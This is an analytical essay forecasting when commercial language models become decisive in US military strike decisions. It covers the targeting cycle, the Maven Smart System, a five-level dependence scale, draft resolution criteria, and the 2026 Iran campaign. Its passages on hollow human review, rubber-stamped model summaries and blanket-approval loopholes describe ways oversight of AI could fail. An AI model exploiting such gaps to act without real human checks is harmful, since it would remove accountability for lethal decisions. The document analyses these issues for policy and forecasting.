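# Forecasting when commercial AI models become decisive in military decisions to kill

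## How a strike is decided and where language models enter

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and suited to many uses. The best known are language models, which take in and produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are commercial examples. In late 2024 Claude became the first of them to reach the US military's classified networks, where it worked inside software that helps staff find targets and plan strikes. Such software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides.

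Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes this together with his next claim, that AI tools can cut work that takes hours or days to seconds. Even if both claims are true, they don't establish how much of the decision rests on the software. Forecasting when a commercial model becomes decisive requires knowing what the decision consists of, who makes each part of it, and where a model's output reaches them.

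### From the commander's request to the damage report

As an invented example, an enemy navy keeps anti-ship missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a port town, across the road from a clinic. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Central Command, Cooper's headquarters) describes the American targeting process in six steps, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

The process starts when a commander asks for options, such as ways to keep a shipping lane open. An intelligence directorate then uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. The warehouse becomes one entry, with its location and the reasons for thinking it holds missiles. The directorate also keeps no-strike lists of places such as schools, and the clinic belongs on one. These records go out of date. In the 2026 war with Iran,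 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 175 people by Defense One's count, apparently because the target data still listed the building as part of the military base next door.

A specialist called a weaponeer chooses a munition for the warehouse. The choice depends on the effect the commander wants, since closing a building for a week takes less force than destroying its contents. A lawyer tells the commander what consequences the strike would have, mainly for the clinic. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use it to write tasking orders for the units that will fly.

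For aircraft, this last stretch follows a 72-hour cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time and that its timelines go back to the Vietnam War. If the flying day begins at 6 a.m. on Friday, the commander's guidance arrives at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. Staff nominate and rank targets from Tuesday evening until the list closes at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. Between Wednesday morning and Thursday noon, planners settle the weapon for each target and allocate aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. (Joshi places weaponeering before the war plan, while the air tasking cycle includes it in each round of planning. Presumably both happen, the second time with the aircraft actually available.) The air tasking order is out by Thursday evening, with targets, times, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points. Crews fly on Friday. Analysts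 then compare imagery and mission reports to judge whether the bombs destroyed the missiles, and this damage assessment informs a later target list.

Much of the listing is done in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands struggle to keep their copies consistent. Say an analyst learns on Wednesday that the navy has emptied the warehouse and the clinic has moved patients in. The analyst moves the building from the target list to the no-strike list, but a planner working from Tuesday's copy may still send an aircraft to strike it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite this kind of version error as a cause of civilian harm and a reason to put everything into one shared system.

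If the missiles leave the warehouse by truck on Thursday, the cycle is too slow. A separate process, dynamic targeting, handles targets that nobody planned for, using a few aircraft on alert. The same judgements about identity, weapon and civilian harm have to be made while the trucks can still be hit.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It is one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017 and also produces separate image-recognition models. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that had access to unpublished Palantir documents.

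Maven draws many data feeds into one map. Central Command's version took in 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The feeds can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. In the warehouse example, a box might appear around a launcher at the loading bay. An analyst confirms the label and sees an intercept from the same street on the map. The user can then select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, which an algorithm ranks by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

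None of this strictly needs a language model, and much of the time a model saves is time spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

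In the most frequently quoted result about Maven, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people in exercises matched the work of a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result applies to the Army's targeting process for artillery and missiles, where Maven can pass target data and fire orders straight to the guns' command system once a human approves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no equivalent system for the 72-hour air cycle in open reporting, though they add that secrecy limits what they can see. The exercises took place between 2022 and 2024, and Palantir announced its partnership to put Claude on classified networks only in November 2024, so the gain cannot measure what a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, adds.

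Language models enter through another layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects an outside company's model to the data and tools in Maven. An analyst can then ask in plain English what has moved near the warehouse since Monday. CSIS lists three tools. Maven Threads lets users work on documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and release functions that run on a language model. Logic is probably the most important to monitor, because a unit could use it to add a model's output to a routine step, such as a summary attached to every new target file, without anyone outside the unit hearing of it.

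### Computer vision, language models and autonomous weapons

Press coverage often calls all of this "AI", which hides differences that matter for the forecast. A computer-vision model does a narrow job. Engineers train it on images of certain objects, and it marks similar objects in new images. It can fail when the scene changes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. The model may also give a wrong label with high confidence, but the analyst can look at the marked object and disagree.

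A general-purpose language model is trained on web text, books, code and other data, and is not designed for targeting. It could summarize forty reports on the warehouse in a paragraph. Its best-known fault is hallucination, a fluent statement that the evidence does not support. If the summary contains a false claim that the building holds missiles, the analyst has no image to check it against and must go back to the forty reports, which is the work the model was meant to save. Newer commercial models accept images as well as text, so the distinction between language models and computer vision is less clear than it was.

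An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't require any particular kind of AI. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s ran on expert-system software and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. Maven, as CSIS describes it, is not an autonomous weapon, because a user orders each strike. Language models could therefore shape most decisions to kill even if no autonomous weapons were used.

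A human is *in the loop* if a person must approve each action, as when an officer has to authorise the strike on the warehouse. A human is *on the loop* if the system starts actions itself while a person watches and can stop them, as with an air-defence crew that has turned on automatic mode. Both phrases concern formal authority, so an officer who clicks after five seconds is as much in the loop as one who studies the file for an hour. There are also several loops, since different people may confirm the label, nominate the target, choose the weapon and give the order, and a model's text could reach any of them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that several Western militaries ask only for "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, and that the degree of oversight in the Iran strikes remains unclear.

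### What language models are known to do

The most direct testimony about use comes from two former officials. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS draws on. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, spoke to Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March 2026. Kahn described Claude as a chatbot that sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled places, with no connection to anything that could fire. For several steps of the process, the only evidence is a demonstration or a proposal.

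| Step | Described use | Demonstration or proposal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and options | Batir: helping analysts interpret enemy intent and develop courses of action | A 2023 Palantir demonstration, in which an assistant proposes courses of action and the analyst carries one forward | Whether commanders choose among options that a model drafted |
| Target database and no-strike list | Kahn: summarising large amounts of information. Batir: finding patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections | A March 2026 Palantir post, in which AIP agents analyse detections from outside systems and suggest next steps | Whether staff nominate or clear targets on a model's summary alone |
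| Weapon matching | None specific to language models; an algorithm ranks the options | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can do weaponeering reliably, but would have them collect the inputs | Whether AIP assistants can call on the ranking algorithm |
| Legal advice | None for strikes; CSIS reports a model-powered policy library for sharing intelligence with allies | None | Whether lawyers read model summaries. RUSI lists collateral damage estimates among AI-enabled tasks without naming the type of model |
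| War plan and tasking orders | None | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that generative AI could draft the special instructions that go with the order | Whether classified planning tools already do this |
| Carrying out the strike | Kahn: Claude could not issue a weapon command | None | Whether the same limit holds for later models |
| Damage assessment | None specific to language models; Defense One notes that Maven's assessment tools are older than they are | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to speed up the reporting | How far this has gone |

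Most of the described uses come early in the process, when staff decide what they are looking at and what the choices are. How much they matter there is disputed. Defense One calls Claude an add-on to Maven, "not a necessary component", because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage predate language models and because Claude does not itself recommend targets. According to Defense One, Claude instead serves as a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise the other modules.

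Other reports give the model a more direct role in targeting. According to Capital Brief, the Washington Post's sources described Claude as a key part of the Iran campaign through Maven, which they said provides real-time targeting and target prioritisation. They attributed the prioritising to Maven, but readers have often attributed it to Claude. A BBC report, as summarised for the Taiwanese site Newtalk by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, said that Claude itself organised satellite and drone imagery and helped identify potential military targets. An anonymous official in Manson's book said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without saying how anyone measured it.

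Defense One's first reason shows that Maven once worked without a language model, but not that staff could keep up their present pace without one. If the fivefold figure is even roughly right, they could not. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an interface that chooses which five of the forty reports about the warehouse an officer reads influences the outcome even if it never recommends a strike. A list of the functions that units have built on AIP would settle the matter, but no such list is public. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reports that Maven uses multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's "Claude code", which leaves it unclear whether Claude runs inside those workflows or only helped someone write them.

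### Whose models were in classified use in late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide chatbot portal, can be set aside here. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), but the approval covers unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), while Maven runs on classified networks.

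The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced on 1 May 2026, names eight companies for classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX by then included xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). But an agreement is weak evidence of use. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools.

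Better evidence came in September from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Claude, and that they found Grok faster than both. By his account, all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", and about 90 percent of classified work overall had also moved. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. The remaining 10 percent of classified work may explain the difference. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC story, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 6 October.

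That leaves OpenAI's and xAI's models as the ones an official has publicly said are in Maven. Google has its classified agreement, but Michael did not mention Gemini among the models that Maven's users had tried. He also did not tell the reporters which steps of targeting the new models are used for.

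## Defining the event so that a forecast can be settled

Even if Michael had told the reporters exactly which steps of targeting ChatGPT and Grok now work on, two forecasters could still disagree about whether the models had become decisive if neither had written down beforehand what would count. Forecasting sites handle this with resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether a forecast event happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, compares these criteria to small print and describes people who predict an event correctly but lose the bet on a technicality.

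One such dispute began in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared on social media that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a firm out of defense contracts. Traders had been betting on this in Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026), and the bet resolved YES. Anthropic then said that nobody had formally adopted the designation. The market's creator asked the moderators to reopen the bet and added a rule that a tweet without the legal paperwork would not be enough. Traders put the reopened option at 97 percent. This dispute arose even though the event was a public act by a named official. Dependence on a model comes with no announcement or paperwork, so its criteria need more care.

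### Why a human signature cannot be the test

The easiest condition to write down is based on formal authority, so that the event happens on the day a machine instead of a person makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make that decision would then mean that the event has not happened, however much the work behind the decision had changed.

According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. If fifty officers on ten-hour shifts had to approve every target, they would have an average of 30 minutes for each at 1,000 targets a day and six minutes at 5,000. The staffing is hypothetical, and Manson's figures may include targets that never reach an approving officer. But the officers would have the same authority in both cases, and a count of their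 signatures would show the increase in approvals but not the shorter time spent on each.

Technical capacity is a poor test too, because a machine may be able to do more than its users let it do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A forecaster who went by capability would count the Altius as an autonomous weapon even though its users were not using it as one.

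The Pentagon requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Two honest judges could therefore read the same strike file and disagree about whether the judgement was appropriate, though the vagueness may be sensible policy. A forecast question that can be settled has to be about what people do with a model's output and what they could do without it.

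### A five-level scale

The scale below is a working definition made for this forecast, with no official standing. "The model" can mean several commercial models working together.

| Level | What the model does | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff aid | Saves clerical time, while staff reach their conclusions from the sources | It drafts a cover note for a target file that an analyst has already finished |
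| 2. Checked advice | Offers options or ranked targets that people check independently, at a pace they could keep up without it | It proposes the warehouse, and an analyst goes back to the images and intercepts before nominating it |
| 3. Load-bearing | Staff could not decide strikes at the same pace and quality without it, or they normally act on its output without an independent check | Its summary places missiles in the building, and an officer approves the strike on the summary alone |
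| 4. Monitored action | Starts actions that lead to a strike unless a person stops them | It sends the order to fire on a truck leaving the warehouse, and an officer has 30 seconds to cancel |
| 5. Independent action | Selects and engages targets without further human input | It runs on a patrolling drone, finds the truck and attacks |

A level describes a use of a model, so the same copy of ChatGPT can be a staff aid for planners and load-bearing for intelligence analysts. Levels 1 to 3 measure how far people rely on the model, whereas levels 4 and 5 depend on who starts the action, so a military need not reach the levels in order. For example, a navy could try a level 4 system on one ship while the rest of the fleet used language models only for cover notes.

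A command reaches level 3 if it depends on the model for either *pace* or *judgement*. A staff that checks every nomination against the raw images may still depend on the model for pace, because without it they would find only a fifth as many targets. Staff who have stopped checking may depend on it for judgement, even if they could easily do the work by hand. No modern headquarters could keep its pace without radios or Excel either, so a forecaster should record which condition a command has met. Dependence for pace makes a model hard to give up, while dependence for judgement means that the model's mistakes reach the target, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a machine decides.

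### Tests for level 3

The removal test takes the model away and measures what happens to the number, speed and quality of strike decisions. The staff, the sources and the standard for approval have to stay the same so that any change can be attributed to the model. If Manson's figures are right and count strike decisions, the number would fall by 80 percent. The forecaster has to choose a threshold in advance. A fall of half seems reasonable, since a command that lost half its output would probably have to change its plans. A rough measure of quality is the share of struck targets that damage assessments found to match their description in the file.

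The test's result depends heavily on what is removed. Taking away all of Maven would do far more damage than taking away only its language models. Staff who lost only the language models would fall back on the earlier Maven, which the Substack writer benvanroo calls combat-tested in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*. The result also depends on when it is measured, since staff are slowest on the first day and the command may bring in more analysts within three months. A window of about 30 days would detect dependence even if the command later recovered. Outsiders can hope to see the test only by accident, in a network outage, an exercise with the model switched off or a dispute with a supplier.

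The share of recommendations that reviewers override is easier to collect but also easier to misread. If they reject 1 in 100, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. To tell which, the override rate has to be compared with the model's error rate. If later checks show that 5 in every 100 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who rejected only 1 let at least 4 errors through. A command can also directly measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding known ones to the queue, such as a file that lists the clinic as a missile store.

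The time spent on a review is informative mainly when it is very short. Six minutes with the original image may be a better check than an hour with the model's summary, because the model did not produce the image. It is more useful to record whether the reviewer opened anything besides the model's output, and who chose that material. If the model picked the intercepts that an officer read, the check was only partly independent. A log of the labels that analysts confirmed in Maven would prove only that someone clicked, and so would establish only formal authority.

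A manual fallback counts if it has named staff who have run it in an exercise within, say, the past year. The older software may be disappearing. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026) explains that Maven automates tasks that soldiers used to do on systems like the Command Post Computing Environment, and that senior instructors are preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators. Someone who joins after the change could be fully qualified on Maven without ever using its predecessor. This is evidence of dependence on Maven, but weak evidence of dependence on language models. The relevant fallback for language models is Maven with the language tools turned off, so forecasters need to find out whether units practise working that way.

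Public user counts don't show which level the users are at. Palantir claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS infers from this that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, but all of them could be at level 1.

### Hard cases

A model that only summarises intelligence is a staff aid as long as analysts read the underlying reports. Once the officers who approve strikes normally read only the summary, the use is at level 3, even though the model has never recommended anything.

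A model that only ranks a list can still decide which targets are hit, even if people chose every target on it. If the list has 300 targets, there are aircraft for 60, and planners work down from the top, the model has chosen which 60 are hit. Checking those 60 would confirm that each is a legitimate target, but not that it should have ranked above the other 240, so an independent check has to include some of the 240 too. This use is level 2 if such checks are made and planners could rank the list themselves in time.

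The Pentagon has also prepared for models that write software, with new guidance that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A model that wrote the targeting software isn't running when an officer decides on a strike, so switching it off that morning doesn't affect the decision. If people reviewed and tested the code, the model was a staff aid to the programmers. But if the model invented a rule that nobody examined, such as raising a building's priority whenever trucks visit at night, every strike that follows the rule rests on an unchecked judgement. That use belongs at level 3, even though no language model is running when the officer decides.

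One operation cannot show that Level 3 has been reached, because Level 3 is about what staff *normally* do. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the US military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. That shows the model was available and that someone found a use for it, but it doesn't establish a norm, even if Claude's contribution was large. For Level 5, however, one lethal attack that a model selected and started would be enough.

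Software that acts through many small steps is harder to classify. Scale AI, an American AI company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and Just Security finds it unclear where these fall under the Pentagon's definitions. A model that sends a surveillance drone back for a second look at the warehouse has started an action, but this isn't level 4 on the scale above, because that level requires an action that ends in a strike unless someone intervenes.

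### One supplier or the whole technology

The Pentagon showed that it could manage without Anthropic when it replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok. Because the replacements are also language models, the switch did not show that it could manage without language models altogether.

The removal test can separate dependence on a *vendor* from dependence on the *technology* if the forecaster specifies what may replace the model. To measure dependence on a vendor, the forecaster removes one company's models and lets other companies' models replace them. To measure dependence on the technology, the forecaster removes every company's models and lets only people and older software replace them. Emil Michael's complaint was about vendors. Vincent reports that Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", and his remedy was to have several. This should lower the Pentagon's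 dependence on any one company, but it may well raise its dependence on the technology, because a fault or dispute at one supplier would no longer force anyone to do the work by hand.

Delay in switching away from a model is also evidence about its vendor. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, reports that the removal of Claude missed its end-of-August target because the model was built into several systems. The delay shows how tightly engineers had integrated one product, but not whether an officer could have judged the warehouse without it.

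Bettors have mostly bet on AI vendors' dealings with the Pentagon. Struct (2026), a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a market with 777 traders on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon would reach a commercial agreement by 30 April 2026. Neither outcome would have shown how much any strike depended on a model.

### What existing forecasts measure

Several published forecasts come closer to the subject. Metaculus, a site that pools its members' estimates, has a 2025 question on when a G20 country will field fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a 2021 question, *Will the United States sign a Treaty*, about banning such weapons. Manifold has a small prediction market called *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* In 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone*. For *Forecasting the AI and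 Nuclear Landscape* (2022), which covers nuclear weapons, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues collected estimates for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) from Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who rank in the top 2 percent on the site.

| Forecast | Event | Date of figures | Forecasters | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A G20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human in the loop | 2025 (opened 19 May) | 17 | Median May 2031; a quarter of the probability before late April 2029, a quarter after July 2037, 7.4% after January 2050 | 5 |
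| Manifold | Generative AI authorises and carries out a lethal strike before 2027 | March 2026 | 5 | 11% | 4 or 5 |
| Wehsener and colleagues | A neural network is an essential component of nuclear command by January 2028 | September 2022 | Pro Forecaster team | US 20%, China 15% | Near 3 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | The US military acknowledges a lethal attack by an autonomous drone | August 2021 to January 2022 | Not applicable | Voided | 5 |
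| Metaculus | The US signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | October 2025 | 48 | 5% | Law on 5 |

The concentration on level 5 follows the United Nations talks, which have historically focused on autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Some participants argue that decision-support systems for targeting raise similar concerns and should be included.

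By October 2025 the Metaculus median for a G20 country was April 2031, still with 17 forecasters. Both medians predate the Iran war, and both seem late given the question's wording. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that Russia deployed an autonomous attack drone called the V2U in February 2025, three months before the question opened. The drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Russia is in the G20, so on a literal reading the event may have happened before anyone forecast it. Presumably the forecasters had in mind something larger or better proven. The wording also covers every kind of AI, so the question could resolve YES because of a small vision model on a drone, with no commercial language model involved.

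Manifold's rules are much more exact. The system must use generative AI, identify the target independently and start the strike, and a ministry, a recognised international body or at least two major news organisations must confirm it. A strike counts as YES if a person was watching but didn't intervene in time, so the market combines levels 4 and 5. A system that only recommends targets while a person authorises the firing counts as NO, so the market would resolve NO even if Maven's language models proposed 5,000 targets and officers approved them all without reviewing any. The market's 11 percent probability comes from five traders, so it deserves hardly any weight even for levels 4 and 5.

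The RAND question required a statement from someone with authority to speak, so a secret autonomous attack would not have counted. Even when an attack is public, whether it was autonomous can stay in dispute for years. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya, but the manufacturer denies that it was autonomous. An administrator eventually voided the RAND question.

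Only the nuclear forecast comes near level 3, because it uses the words "essential component". But its criteria weaken that wording by allowing a neural network whose output an older system verifies, which resembles level 2, and by covering jobs such as removing noise from signals as well as target selection. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the American nuclear command system was not ready for rapid adoption of AI (FAS 2025), which is a reason to go somewhat below the 20 percent for the United States.

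That forecast is valuable because of how it treats secrecy. The neural network has to be in place by January 2028, but public evidence of it may arrive as late as January 2038. One forecaster put the chance of American adoption at 60 percent and the chance that it would become public at 35 percent, which multiply to 21 percent. For China, the same person's estimates were 70 and 15 percent, which multiply to 10.5 percent. The group as a whole also thought China was more likely to adopt, but its published figures were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. A reader who took those figures as chances of adoption would wrongly conclude that the United States was the more likely adopter.

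Forecasts about treaties and pledges are easier to settle because signatures are public, though the results can still surprise forecasters. In *Of the top 10 AI companies*, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus forecasters how many of the ten would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six to do so, and two did. But a company that made this pledge could still sell a model that ranks targets.

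### Three questions that could be settled

The draft questions below all concern US forces. A commercial foundation model includes any version that a developer or the government has tuned for military use, since otherwise the military-tuned models that Vincent describes might not count. The event must happen by 31 December 2028, and the evidence must be public by 31 December 2031. Acceptable evidence is an official report, a court record, sworn testimony from an official with direct knowledge, or reports by two major news organisations that each have their own sources. Without such evidence the answer is NO, so a probability for YES has to combine the chance that the event happens with the chance that such evidence becomes public, as in the nuclear example. Each question should state its definitions in full rather than just cite the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, because the White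 House ordered an update of the directive in 2026 and its definitions could change before the question is settled.

For level 3:

> Will any US combatant command have met either of these conditions for 30 consecutive days? (a) With all commercial foundation models switched off, the same staff, using their remaining software, would have approved fewer than half as many targets for strike, to the same standard. (b) In most strike approvals that used a model's output, nobody who reviewed the target consulted any other evidence about it.

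The phrase "all commercial foundation models" means that a change of vendor does not settle the question. Condition (a) describes something that may never happen, so the evidence would have to come from an outage, an exercise or an official estimate. Condition (b) has a loophole, because a command could set up its software so that the approval button works only after the reviewer has opened the original image. Every reviewer would then have consulted other evidence, even if some looked at it for only one second, and the forecast would resolve NO although reviewers checked no more than before. A test with planted errors would expose this if the command ran one and published the result.

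For level 4:

> Will US forces have killed a person in a strike where a commercial foundation model gave the order to fire on a particular target, and the order took effect because nobody cancelled it?

Blanket approval creates a loophole here. An officer might approve in advance every missile launcher within a ten-kilometre square for the next twelve hours. The model would then pick each launcher and send each order, but the Pentagon could maintain that a person had authorised them all. Its directive already lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator selected. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive, and says it is unclear whether they may hunt the tanks one by one. Adding "and no person had approved that individual target" to the question would close the loophole,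 but would also count some strikes that the Pentagon regards as ordinary.

For level 5:

> Will a US weapon have killed a person after a commercial foundation model both selected the target and started the attack, with no human input once the weapon was active?

This wording fails if two models divide the work. A language model on a server could choose the district and the type of vehicle and dispatch a drone, and a small vision model on board could find a matching truck and attack it. Neither model would have done both things, so the question would resolve NO, even though no person chose the truck. Counting the whole network as one system would fix that, but then an autonomous drone would qualify merely because ChatGPT had drafted its flight plan.

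## What the Iran war and the removal of Claude showed

No public evidence yet settles the draft question about level 3, but events in 2026 came closer than anything before them. US forces used Claude in a large air campaign against Iran. The day before the campaign began, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, so the Pentagon had to plan how to remove the model from its targeting software while using that software to fight the war.

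### What people said Claude did

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and by mid-February there were reports that they had used Claude. According to Defense One's summary, Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, which could mean anything from comparing routes to editing a briefing. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published two weeks before the Iran war, quoted an unnamed official who conceded that the military would find it difficult to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. The official was comparing Claude with other models, so the remark is little evidence of how staff would manage without any.

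The campaign against Iran began on 28 February. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Admiral Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. According to White House figures cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

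Several reports describe Claude as part of this effort. The best known is a Washington Post story, reprinted as The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). CBS News used its own sources for *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* and, later in March, for *How the military is using AI in war*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke about the software at a Palantir conference on 12 March. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported his remarks on replacing Claude.

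| Claim | Who made it | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Helps provide real-time targeting and target prioritisation | Three unnamed people, in The News | Maven |
| In daily use across most parts of the military | Two of the same people | Claude together with Maven |
| Used in the opening attack and still in use days later | Two unnamed sources, in CBS News | Claude |
| Mainly sifts intelligence reports, summarises them and finds patterns | One unnamed source, in CBS News | Claude |
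| Lists targets by type, ranks them, and makes new lists after damage reports | Klare, without giving a source | Claude and Maven combined |
| Identifies targets, picks the unit to strike them and generates courses of action | Stanley, in Klare | Maven |
| Sifts vast amounts of data in seconds | Cooper, in Klare | "A variety of advanced AI tools" |
| In use in the Iran operations, with more than a month needed to start moving off it | Stanley, in Bloomberg | Anthropic's products |

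The named officials talked about Maven or about AI in general. Stanley came closest to confirming Claude's part, but he did not describe its tasks. Former officials Lauren Kahn and Sean Batir did describe such tasks, but they were talking about Claude's work for the military in general. The evidence of what Claude did in this war is mostly anonymous and appeared during a public quarrel. People close to Anthropic or Palantir had a reason to make Claude sound indispensable, and people close to Hegseth had a reason to make it sound easy to replace. The most modest account came from the source who told CBS News that Claude mostly summarises reports and that targeting remains "human-driven". That account also best matches Kahn's.

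### How much the campaign depended on it

The Post's sources thought the Pentagon would find it hard to give up Claude. Defense One called Claude an add-on and pointed out that Palantir's AIP already gave users access to certain other models before Claude reached the classified networks. Both could be right, since a tool that is easy to replace in principle can still be hard to replace during a war.

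Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told CBS News that you could fight a war without AI, though it would be "less desirable", and that traditional arms companies had supplied 98 percent of the weapons in this one. He also said that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, at a scale no earlier campaign had matched. A command that again needed days for that analysis could still bomb Iran, but it would presumably hit fewer targets, and the removal test measures that loss. Montgomery was speaking of AI as a whole, so his remarks do not show how much Claude contributed compared with the computer vision and ranking algorithms used alongside it.

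Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision is compatible with level 3. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army information operations officer, is more specific. In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), he writes that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. If analysts verify each item against the original sources, the command doesn't depend on the model for judgement. But Fecteau is describing how the process is supposed to work, and he takes his account of Claude from open reporting. He also worries that operators "increasingly validate model logic" instead of challenging it.

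By Katrina Manson's figures, Maven could reportedly manage 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. The campaign in Iran averaged about 340 a day, roughly a third of the lower figure. On this rough comparison, Central Command might have struck just as many targets without Claude on most days, because aircraft and munitions would have run short before analysis did.

That comparison probably makes the older software look more capable than it was. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) describes the gain as an increase in the number of targets the military could "process", and staff process many targets that the military never strikes. Montgomery estimated that staff were processing about a thousand a day, which would have put Maven without language models right at its limit. He also said the military was striking most of them, but that would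 be more than 500 strikes a day, which doesn't fit the White House's count unless he meant the busiest days. The command may also have used the gain to assign fewer analysts to each target, in which case switching Claude off would have disrupted the work immediately. The Pentagon has not released the staffing figures that would show whether it did.

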